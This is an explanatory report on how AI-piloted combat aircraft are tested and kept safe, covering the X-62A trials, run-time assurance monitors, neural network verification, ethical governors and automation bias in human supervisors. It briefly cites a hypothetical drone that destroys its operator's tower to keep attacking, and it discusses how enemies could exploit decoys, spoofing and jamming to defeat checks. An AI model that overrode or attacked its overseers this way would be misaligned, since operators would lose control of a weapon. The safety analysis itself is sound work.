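Even a large and varied sample of test missions can underestimate how often the aircraft will fail against an enemy who exploits its faults. Suppose the aircraft attacks wrongly only when a decoy transmits at one particular strength, which happens by chance on one mission in 100,000. Testers who flew 30,000 missions would probably not see it happen. An enemy who discovered that strength could set every decoy to it, and the aircraft would then attack wrongly almost every time it met one.

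### The X-62A

The best public example of learned software going through most of these stages comes from the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that its controls can imitate other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the aircraft, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, used it for a programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE). ACE's AI pilots, or *agents*, learned to dogfight largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in simulation and receives a score for the results.

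DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme started with simulated F-16s. In August 2020, the winner of a contest between agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Defense News (2024) reports that it won five out of five, but that the agents had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The programme added the rules against breaking the aircraft before the agents flew a real jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

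DARPA first tested air-combat software in live flight in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. It reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Shield AI, one of the suppliers, considered its software ready for live flight only if it won more than 90% of the simulated fights it started as the attacker and was shot down in fewer than 10% of those it started as the defender. In the air, however, pilots found that the software closed in too aggressively when trying to take a gun shot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added this to the training, and the company says that precision and safety improved on later flights. Shield AI concluded that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one".

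In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and then made nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 mph. Two pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time, but Defense News reports that they never had to. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in a DARPA video who says that the agents did not violate any training rules. Officials would not reveal how often the AI won. ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely.

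The software changed constantly during these tests. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, puts the total at more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Aerospace America reports that engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the jet was taxiing or already airborne, and that the crews switched between agents from several suppliers. (Accounts disagree about whether the 21 flights include the dogfights or came before them.)

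If one version of the software had flown all 21 flights, and each flight counted as one trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of pilot takeovers would be about 13% per flight. Each flight included several test exercises, so there were more than 21 trials, but no single version flew in all of them. The clean record is therefore better evidence about the test team than about any particular version. It shows that a careful team with safety pilots can fly experimental learned software near another jet without an accident, which many people might have doubted in 2020, but not how often a finished product would fail with nobody aboard.

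An uncrewed aircraft needs some other safeguard. In July 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory used machine-learning software it had developed to fly the uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie for three hours. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* says the flight proved a "multi-layer safety framework", a set of built-in limits on what the software could do.

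#### Missile evasion and interception

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, an X-62A project that trained agents to dodge missiles. According to Aerospace America, dozens of agents began in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best ones moved on to more detailed simulations, and at least five reached a final set of about six live flights that autumn, in which the missiles were still simulated. A trial ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit by it or exceeded a safety limit.

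In *domain randomisation*, engineers train the agent in many slightly wrong simulators instead of trying to build one perfect one. The simulators vary in, for example, the aircraft's weight or the delay in its controls, so the agent can't rely on the details of any one of them. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, described the hope that real conditions would fall within the simulated range.

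Wang and two other participants, one of them a Lockheed manager, agreed that the agents' skills had carried over to real flight. Lockheed claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points (The Aviationist, 2026). Neither account includes a figure for how closely the flights matched the simulations, so it is hard to judge how robust the transfer was. The participants were also not trying to measure how reliably the agents escaped missiles, since some were impossible to avoid.

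The second project, HAVE HEAT, ended in April 2026 and gave an AI agent data from a real infrared sensor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the AI locked onto its target itself, whereas people had done this in the 2024 dogfights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Even if the AI made only 27 attempts and all succeeded, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 10% at 95% confidence.

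*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had criticized the X-62A for lacking real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. HAVE HEAT dealt with the lack of real sensors, but the published accounts describe intercepting a T-38 jet, not telling it apart from a friendly fighter or an airliner. A planned radar upgrade may make it possible to test whether the software can make that distinction, but the Air Force did not expect more elaborate flights with the radar until early 2027. So far, the X-62A has mostly shown that learned software can fly a fighter, and has provided much less evidence about whether it can choose the right target.

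### Why learned software is hard to certify

In the 2024 DARPA video, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there was no civil or military pathway to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems, because such agents are difficult to understand and verify.

Certifiers of ordinary flight software rely heavily on *traceability*. Engineers write down each requirement, link it to the code that carries it out, and link that code to tests. If the requirement is to stay at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, an engineer can point to the lines that calculate the distance and the lines that turn the aircraft away. An inspector can also trace any line back to the requirement it serves, and find lines that serve none and could cause unintended behaviour.

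A neural network has requirements and tests, but its behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers usually can't say which of those numbers meet a particular requirement, such as keeping the aircraft 1,000 feet away. A standard measure of thoroughness, whether the tests have run every line of code, also loses most of its value. A typical network does the same multiplications on a picture of a bus as on a picture of a missile launcher, so one picture can run all of the code.

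The requirements are also a problem, because nobody can write a complete description of what a missile launcher looks like from the air. The training images therefore serve as part of the specification. If they include no launchers under snow, an inspector reading the written requirements will not notice the gap.

Engineers cannot reliably predict the software's failure rate from development statistics, such as how quickly testers stopped finding defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that declines to give guidance on such methods because the available ones did not produce results that deserved confidence. It also notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

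### Searching for failures and arguing from evidence

Engineers can make up for some of this by choosing trials more carefully. In a failure search, they measure how close each simulated mission came to a wrong attack, then change the conditions to bring the next one closer. For the radar mission, a program might vary the second emitter's position and signal strength, and the aircraft's direction of approach. If the aircraft scored the real radar at 80 and this decoy at 60, the program would strengthen the decoy's signal in steps until the aircraft chose wrongly. A few hundred such runs could find a fault that would appear only once in 100,000 random missions.

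The search is good at finding faults, but a search that finds none doesn't provide a 3/*n* bound, because the trials were not a random sample. To turn the results into an overall failure rate, engineers have to estimate how often each situation occurs, multiply that by how often the aircraft fails in it, and add up the results for all situations.

Suppose a search for failures shows that a certain kind of decoy brings the aircraft close to a wrong attack. Suppose also that such decoys appear on one mission in 1,000. Testers run 300 random missions with these decoys and see no failures. The failure rate on such missions is probably below 1 in 100, so the decoys add less than 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. Purely random testing would have needed about 300,000 missions to include 300 with these decoys. This reduction in testing depends on the decoys being that rare. If an enemy places them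 on half of all missions, testers can conclude from the same results only that the decoys probably add less than 1 in 200 to the overall rate.

A *safety case* organizes such evidence into a structured argument. It starts with a claim, such as "over open desert, this aircraft will attack something other than a military radar on fewer than one mission in 10,000". Engineers divide this into smaller claims about the detector, the simulator, the communications link and so on, and attach evidence and assumptions to each. A reviewer can then see, for example, that the claim about decoys rests on simulation alone. When the software changes, engineers can work out which parts of the argument need new evidence.

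Dividing the claim can also make it look much easier to prove. Suppose the detector misidentifies something on at most one mission in 100, and a separate check misses at most one misidentification in 100. If these failures are independent, a wrong attack would occur on at most one mission in 10,000, and testers could show this with 300 trials of each part without a failure, instead of 30,000 of the whole aircraft. But Butler and Finelli warned against assuming independence. If the check tends to fail in the same conditions as the detector, the true rate could be close to 1 in 100, and only trials of the two parts together would reveal it.

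### Are these methods enough?

There is a good argument that testing can show the aircraft will behave as intended. The requirement of no more than one failure in a billion comes from systems such as an airliner's flight controls, which have to work on every flight, whereas a weapon can usually hold its fire when its confidence is low. Commanders can also restrict the weapon to the conditions covered by its safety case. Within those conditions, flight tests mainly check the simulator, which takes far fewer flights than measuring a rare failure directly. If the real aircraft behaves as predicted on 100 varied flights, engineers have some reason to believe the simulator's predictions for the next 100,000.

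Test flights of the X-62A showed that the AI closed in for a shot differently from how it had in simulation, and engineers corrected the difference within the test programme. The developers of Have Remy also worked on software that monitors whether an agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation. If such monitoring works well, every flight will also test the simulator's accuracy.

A simulator leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. Domain randomisation doesn't solve this, because it varies only the quantities that engineers have put into the simulator, such as weight or wind. A million simulated flights would not have revealed the F-22's date-line fault if none of them crossed the International Date Line. Simulators can also share a mistake with the software they test. If a simulator gets an aircraft's weight from the same faulty calculation as the autopilot, the error won't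 show up until the real aircraft flies.

In the Have Remy project, test pilot students had watched the agents perform in a detailed simulator before the live flights. On one of those flights, to turn left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The maneuver was harmless and may have been a clever way to dodge a missile, and the participants counted the project as a success. But an agent can pass through several levels of simulation and still do something its crew finds strange.

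Defenders of simulation can reply that real flights include things that nobody foresaw. Testers can also use a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation to estimate the chance that the next flight will bring a new kind of surprise. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of flights, so if 200 flights have produced six such one-off surprises, the chance is roughly 6 in 200, or 3%. If that figure kept falling even as testers added new places, weather and sensors, the programme would have a much stronger case that its simulator was nearly complete.

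This reply works fairly well for natural conditions and for the aircraft's own faults, because test flights take place in the same air as real missions. It works less well for the enemy. Red teams, who play the enemy in tests, can invent decoys and jamming that the designers hadn't considered, and a good team will find many weaknesses. But a real enemy will have different equipment and much more at stake, and may save its best methods for the war. On the evidence so far, testing could support a moderate claim about a fixed version of the software in conditions the testers have tried, such as a failure rate below 1 in 100 or perhaps 1 in 1,000. A claim of a rate below 1 in 10,000 against an enemy who is trying to make the aircraft fail would rest mainly on the testers' confidence that they had thought of everything the enemy might do.

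## Can built-in limits keep the aircraft safe when its decisions cannot be fully tested?

Testing cannot fully verify the complex software that makes an aircraft's decisions, so engineers can also restrict what that software can do. In *run-time assurance*, a simple, checked monitor takes over from the software when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit.

### How run-time assurance works

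The aircraft carries a *primary controller*, which may be a neural network or anything else, along with a monitor and a backup controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions of this arrangement. A typical one repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes an action, such as banking left by 20 degrees.
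2. The monitor predicts where the action would take the aircraft, and whether the backup could still keep it within its limits afterwards.
3. If the backup could, the action goes to the controls unchanged.
4. If not, the backup takes over and flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already verified, such as a level turn.
5. When the aircraft is clear of the limit, the primary controller gets control back.

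The monitor has to look ahead because it can be too late to save an aircraft even before it breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no backup could stop it in time.

The big advantage is that the safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup, which are simple enough to verify. Engineers don't have to verify them again when the primary controller changes. This would suit the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, because the Air Force wants to be able to replace one supplier's mission software with another's. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

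The idea comes from the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running. *GURU* (2026) traces later work on flight control and spacecraft back to Sha's 2001 account of Simplex. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes an adaptation for neural networks, the Neural Simplex Architecture, in which a network flies until the monitor can no longer guarantee safety, and then a verified controller takes over.

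In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for bounding the behaviour of unmanned aircraft with built-in limits. American and European regulators have since issued guidance on machine-learning software in aircraft, but *GURU* lists the joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014. Here the primary controller is the pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the pilot can override the system.

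In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In December 2026, a Lockheed Martin executive credited the anti-crash system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The executive may have been quoting an old count, because the company's undated web page lists the same totals and parts of it date from about 2019. The totals also don't show how often the system failed to prevent a crash or pulled up when it should not have.

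Air Combat Command reports that the developers' trials, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries by the system on 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560. That is far from the one-in-a-billion standard for airliners, but the system only has to work when the pilot has already got into trouble. If pilots got into trouble on one flight in 100,000, and the system then failed once in 560 times, both pilot and system would fail on about one flight in 56 million.

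The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but they may not be if the backup relies on the same equipment. After an F-16 crashed into the sea off Taiwan in January 2026, people asked why the air force had not yet fitted Auto GCAS. A former F-16 instructor warned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) against blaming the crash on its absence. He said Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed. The Air Force Research Laboratory notes that the system also relies on GPS, which an enemy can jam or spoof.

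### Calculating when to intervene

Suppose an armed aircraft must stay on one side of a straight border. It flies at 200 m/s and the backup manoeuvre is a level turn at a bank of 60 degrees. The radius of the turn is

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*)

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. This gives 200² / (9.81 × 1.73), or about 2.4 km. An aircraft flying straight at the border gets closer by exactly one radius before it is flying parallel to it. The turn therefore has to start at least 2.4 km away, plus 200 m for each second of delay. If it takes two seconds to detect the problem and roll into the bank, the aircraft needs about 2.8 km. A tailwind of 20 m/s adds another 380 m or so, which means the monitor has to measure the wind or assume the worst.

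Engineers summarise all this in a function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the aircraft's state: its position, speed, heading and so on. They choose *h* so that the aircraft can still be saved whenever *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, and call those states the *safe set*. For an aircraft flying straight at the border with one second of delay and no wind, *h* could be the distance to the border minus 2,350 m for the turn and 200 m for the delay. At 5 km from the border, *h* is 2,450 m. (For other headings, *h* subtracts less, because the aircraft does not have to turn as far.)

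A basic Simplex monitor waits until *h* is almost zero and then switches to the hard turn. A newer kind of filter intervenes earlier and more gently by limiting how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k* × *h*

With *k* = 0.2 per second, the limit works like this for an aircraft that is still flying straight at the border:

| Value of *h* | Fastest permitted fall in *h* | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
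| 2,450 m | 490 m/s | Nothing, because *h* is falling at only 200 m/s |
| 1,000 m | 200 m/s | Starts to intervene |
| 500 m | 100 m/s | Requires half the maximum rate of turn, or a bank of about 41 degrees |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | Requires the full 60-degree bank |

The smaller *h* gets, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, so it can approach zero but never cross it. The filter changes the primary controller's commands only as much as necessary, and a pilot flying alongside would see a smooth turn instead of a sudden one.

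Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee becomes invalid if the real aircraft behaves too differently from its model. For example, if wing damage limits the bank to 45 degrees, the turn radius grows to about 4.1 km, and an aircraft that starts its turn 2.8 km from the border will cross it.

Two limits can also conflict. Suppose an uncrewed jet must stay at least 30 metres from the crewed fighter beside it, and the border filter orders a turn towards that fighter. Each filter could be correct by itself while no manoeuvre satisfies both. Lockheed Martin and its partners faced a similar problem when they combined ground-collision avoidance with a system that prevents mid-air collisions. The problem becomes harder with several autonomous aircraft, because each one's safety depends on what the others do.

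### Limits on the weapon

Commanders can also limit where, when and at what an aircraft may shoot. In one way this is easier than keeping it inside a border, because the backup is to hold fire, which takes no time or space. But that backup is available only until the weapon leaves the aircraft. A loitering munition can usually abort later than a bomb can, but if it dives at 50 m/s and needs 100 m of height to pull out, its last chance to abort comes two seconds before impact. Holding fire can also be dangerous, for example if an uncrewed jet is defending a crewed fighter from a missile.

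A permitted area must limit where the aircraft's weapons can land as well as where it flies, because a weapon released inside the area can land outside it. Suppose a bomb could land up to 1 km from its aim point if its guidance failed. In a permitted area 10 km square, the software should accept only aim points at least 1 km from every edge, which leaves 64 of the 100 square kilometres. If spoofing could also shift the aircraft's estimate of its own position by 500 m, the margin would have to be 1.5 km, leaving 49 square kilometres.

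A time limit stops the aircraft from acting on old information. In the earlier example, a moving vehicle could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes. If authority to attack expires after three minutes, the aircraft has only about 13 square kilometres to search. The limit also works under jamming, because the aircraft needs only a clock to enforce it.

Some limits on the type of target rely on properties that are easy to measure, such as speed. Designers could bar a weapon meant only for ballistic missiles from firing at anything slower than 600 m/s, which would rule out every airliner. This limit still requires an accurate track. A false track, like the one Hawley blames for the F/A-18 shootdown, could give the wrong speed.

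A release interlock physically prevents the aircraft from releasing a weapon until certain conditions hold. For example, a separate circuit could keep the bomb rack locked until it receives a coded approval from the operator and confirms that the aircraft is inside the permitted area. The mission software could still propose attacks, but it could not carry them out by itself. In 2003, Patriot commanders improvised something similar by putting their launchers on standby, but a single short order removed that safeguard.

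An interlock that requires an operator's approval is safer than one that relies on the operator's veto. If Hamilton's imaginary drone had needed a coded approval from its operator's tower for each release, destroying the tower would have left it unable to fire. However, an enemy could disarm the aircraft by jamming the approvals.

Designers have to decide in advance what the aircraft will do if it loses its control link. It could return to base, circle and wait, or destroy itself. Returning keeps the aircraft but may take it past friendly air defences that cannot identify it, as happened to the Tornado. Self-destruction prevents it from attacking anything after its orders expire, but the wreckage could hit people or property. Designers also have to decide how soon the aircraft should respond. If it turns back as soon as the link drops, a moment of jamming ends its mission, but if it waits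 30 seconds, it flies another 6 km with nobody able to redirect it.

### Proving what a neural network will do

Run-time assurance treats the primary controller as a black box. Other researchers are trying to analyze the controller's neural network and prove that it will always behave correctly. Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, such a proof covers every input in a range, including ones that nobody would think to try.

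The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental version built from 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft's relative position and motion, and scores each of five possible pieces of advice, such as a turn. In 2017, a team at Stanford University used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One was that a network should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. By 2025, the organisers of an annual competition for such programs allowed just under two minutes for each proof.

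Many of these programs work by calculating how large or small each number inside the network could become, but the calculated range can be too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a simple example. Two inputs, *a* and *b*, each lie between −1 and 1. The network calculates *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, then adds the results. The *b*s cancel, so the output is 2*a*, which never exceeds 2. But a program that handles one step at a time calculates that *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* could each be as high as 2, so it gives 4 as the upper limit for the output.

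Suppose engineers need to prove that the output never exceeds 3. It never does, but the crude bound of 4 does not prove it. The program can split each input's range in half and calculate a bound for each of the four resulting cases. If *a* and *b* are both between 0 and 1, for instance, *a* + *b* is at most 2 and *a* − *b* is at most 1, so the output is at most 3. The other three cases give bounds of 3, 1 and 1, which completes the proof.

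Splitting always works eventually, but the number of cases can be enormous. A neuron of the usual type is either on or off, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good programs rule out most of these in large groups. But the Reluplex paper proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

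So how large a network can these programs handle? The answer depends on what they have to prove:

- Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list test problems with networks of up to 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. These are the sizes of the networks in the contest, which is not the same as the sizes the programs could prove something about.
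- Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof of one property for an image classifier with a few million parameters.
- *Veriphi* (2026) reports results for a model with 106 million parameters that plans Airbus cargo logistics. It proved that the model's answer would survive changes of up to 5% in the input for four of the ten problems it tried.
- *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) considers programs that check the network's actual code, including its rounding errors, instead of an idealised version. For these, networks of 64 to 512 neurons are about the limit.

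The largest network in the 2026 contest is still about 700 times smaller than the planning model in Scout AI's demonstration, which has more than 100 billion parameters. The proofs may also be wrong, because the programs that produce them can have bugs. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a correct one, and it includes problems whose answers the organisers already know. These precautions seem wise, given that the 2026 runner-up was a program its developers built with an AI coding tool in about two months.

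For an armed aircraft, specifying correct behavior may be a bigger obstacle than the network's size. The ACAS Xu inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can write down exactly when the network should advise a turn. No such description exists for pictures of a missile launcher, so researchers usually prove a weaker property of image networks called *local robustness*, which means that the network gives the same label to one particular picture and to every picture almost identical to it.

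A network can be locally robust and still mislabel a picture. In one set of problems from the contest, each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range, and the two networks used correctly identify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures. A program could prove that such a network will keep calling a bus a launcher however the pixels change within that range. The proof would not cover snow, a new viewing angle or a camouflage net, all of which change a picture far more. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach and recommends run-time limits to cover what proofs and tests leave out.

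### Why a target is harder to check than an altitude

Run-time limits have a similar weakness for targets. The guarantee that *h*(*x*) stays above zero assumes that the monitor has the correct value of *x*, or at least a limit on how wrong its estimate could be. If an altimeter is accurate to within 20 metres, engineers can add 20 metres to the minimum height. To check whether an object is a lawful target, however, the monitor has to identify the object using cameras and recognition software, which can make the same mistakes as the software being checked. Engineers also have no known margin to add, because the error in a label can't be expressed as an amount, like metres of altitude.

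The limits on an armed aircraft therefore differ in how much they depend on perception:

| Limit | What the monitor must know | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum height | Position and terrain | Spoofed navigation, outdated map |
| Permitted area | Position and reach of the weapon | Spoofed navigation |
| Time limit | The time | Faulty clock |
| Operator's approval | Whether a coded message is valid | Stolen codes, or an operator who approves the wrong target |
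| Type of target | What the object is | The same errors as the targeting software |
| No civilians nearby | Who is present, including indoors | People the sensors cannot detect |

Some researchers are trying to extend Simplex to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a system in which learned software and a simpler safety component work together on perceiving the surroundings as well as on steering. This is promising for avoiding collisions, because a self-driving car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it, so a simple check for any solid object in the way may be enough. But a weapon has to identify the object, and there is no equally simple check for that.

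Simple checks can still catch some mistakes. If launchers of a certain type are 12 metres long, a monitor can measure the object with radar and reject anything shorter than 10 metres. This would protect most cars and vans that the recognition network mistakes for launchers, but not a bus, and an enemy can easily build a decoy of the right length. Failing the check can show that an object is *not* the intended target, but passing it is only weak evidence that it is.

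### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the most ambitious limit of this kind in research for the US Army that he began publishing in 2007. He called it an *ethical governor*, after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. It sits between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks. The governor contains the laws of war and the rules of engagement as a list of constraints, and it permits an attack only if no constraint forbids it and at least one requires it. It then estimates the harm to bystanders and looks for a weapon and a firing position that would reduce that harm. In one simulated test, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected the site.

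The cemetery is an easy case because its location is on a map. The governor only has to compare two positions, much as the border filter does. A rule against attacking civilian vehicles is harder to enforce because the governor relies on the detector's labels. In the earlier example, the detector labels 120 objects as launchers, but only about 20 are valid targets. If the rules permit attacks on launchers, the governor will approve all 120 even though it has applied the rules correctly.

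Designers could set the governor to require at least a 95% probability that the target is labeled correctly. That helps if the recognition software's probabilities are accurate, but the software can assign a high probability to a wrong label when it encounters something unlike its training data. The estimate of harm to bystanders has the same flaw. If a family is inside the house next to the radar and the sensors cannot see through the roof, the governor will count zero civilians and allow the attack.

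A defender of the governor could reply that this criticism blames it for mistakes it did not make. Its job is to stop attacks that are wrong given the information the aircraft has, and some of the failures people worry about are attacks of this kind. Hamilton's drone, for example, had correctly identified the tower and attacked it anyway. Arkin's rules forbid everything they do not require, so they would have forbidden that attack even if nobody had foreseen it. This advantage will matter more as large general-purpose models start to plan missions.

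The governor protects against a planner with bad goals. But misidentification is a more pressing problem for most weapons now in use, and the governor does little to prevent it because it depends on recognition software itself.

Limits on area and time are cruder than Arkin's rules, but they still work when the detector mislabels objects. Suppose unfamiliar conditions raise the detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. In an area with 20 launchers and 480 other objects, it would raise about 48 false alarms, and 29% of its alarms would be right. In an area with 20 launchers and five other objects, it would probably raise at most one false alarm, and about 98% of its alarms would be right. A detector this poor could therefore be acceptable over empty desert but indefensible over a town. Built-in limits can keep the aircraft over the desert, but someone still has to confirm before launch that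 the desert is empty.

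## Does human supervision catch the machine's mistakes?

Recognition software can pick the wrong object without breaking any built-in limit, so air forces also count on a person to stop a wrong attack. The authority to refuse is not enough. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado could have held fire, but they had almost nothing to check the classification against. To prevent a wrong attack, a supervisor needs four things:

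1. *Time* to examine the proposed attack while it can still be stopped.
2. *Independent information* about the target, meaning evidence that does not come from the sensors and software that proposed the attack.
3. *Understanding of the machine's plan*, including what it will do next and why.
4. *A working link* to the aircraft.

The supervisor needs all four at once. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each is present 90% of the time, independently of the others. All four would then be present about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the aircraft attacks unless somebody stops it, about a third of its wrong attacks would go ahead even if the supervisor never made a mistake.

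### One pilot and several aircraft

The Air Force expects the software on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to let one pilot manage several of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI From the Battlefield to the Back Office*. Suppose a fighter pilot directs four CCAs, each CCA proposes a target every two minutes, and the pilot needs 15 seconds to check a proposal. If flying their own jet takes half the pilot's attention, the remaining 60 seconds in every two minutes are just enough to check all four proposals. With six CCAs, the checks would take 90 seconds, so the pilot would have to cut each one to ten seconds or leave some proposals waiting. Even with four CCAs, if all the proposals arrived together, the last would wait at least 45 seconds before the pilot could start checking it.

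Speed has the same effect. Suppose a CCA detects an enemy fighter 60 km away and has to fire before it comes within 30 km. At a closing speed of 600 m/s, the pilot has 50 seconds, enough for three checks in a row, but at 1,200 m/s the pilot has only 25 seconds, enough for one. Time is therefore the first limit on supervision as speed or the number of aircraft rises. The mission record may not show that the pilot ran short of time, because a hurried pilot can still approve the shot. Hartzler and Scielzo, who tested a way for people to report their trust in real time, found that a heavier workload was associated with significantly worse task performance.

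Heavy jamming breaks the link, so an aircraft that needs approval for each attack holds fire. Light jamming can be worse for supervision because it may leave the pilot able to approve an attack but without the picture needed to check it. A 500-kilobyte picture takes four seconds to send at one megabit per second, but almost seven minutes at ten kilobits per second. At that slower rate, a short message such as "launcher, 95%" still arrives in a fraction of a second.

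At long range, the pilot may start with no independent information about the target. The pilot cannot see it through the canopy, and the symbol on the display may come entirely from the CCA's own software. The fighter's radar could provide an independent check, but only if it does not make the same mistakes.

### How often people follow wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this problem in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

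Participants changed 23% of their answers. When the advice came from the AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, which the researchers measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

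However, changing an answer could be right, because about half the advice was correct. The participants were also bad at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they have almost no information of their own, and is weaker evidence about trained pilots.

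Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the earlier participants.

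Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. When the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates that cadets made the mistake 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets did much better, but their supervision still failed for about one in every 12 wrong recommendations, on a task they could check by eye.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more common, and they scored 77% in practice against 52%. (The model adjusts for practice scores and for background in AI, but not for everything that makes a person apply to a military academy.)

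People can also become worse supervisors as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose an aircraft proposes a wrong attack once in 100 missions and its supervisor catches half of them, so one mission in 200 ends in a wrong attack. Engineers then improve the software until it is wrong once in 1,000 missions, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only a tenth of the errors. The rate of wrong attacks falls to about one in 1,100 missions. That is a big improvement, but an official who assumed the supervisor would still catch half would expect one in 2,000.

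### When people reject good advice

The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make distrust far more common than automation bias.

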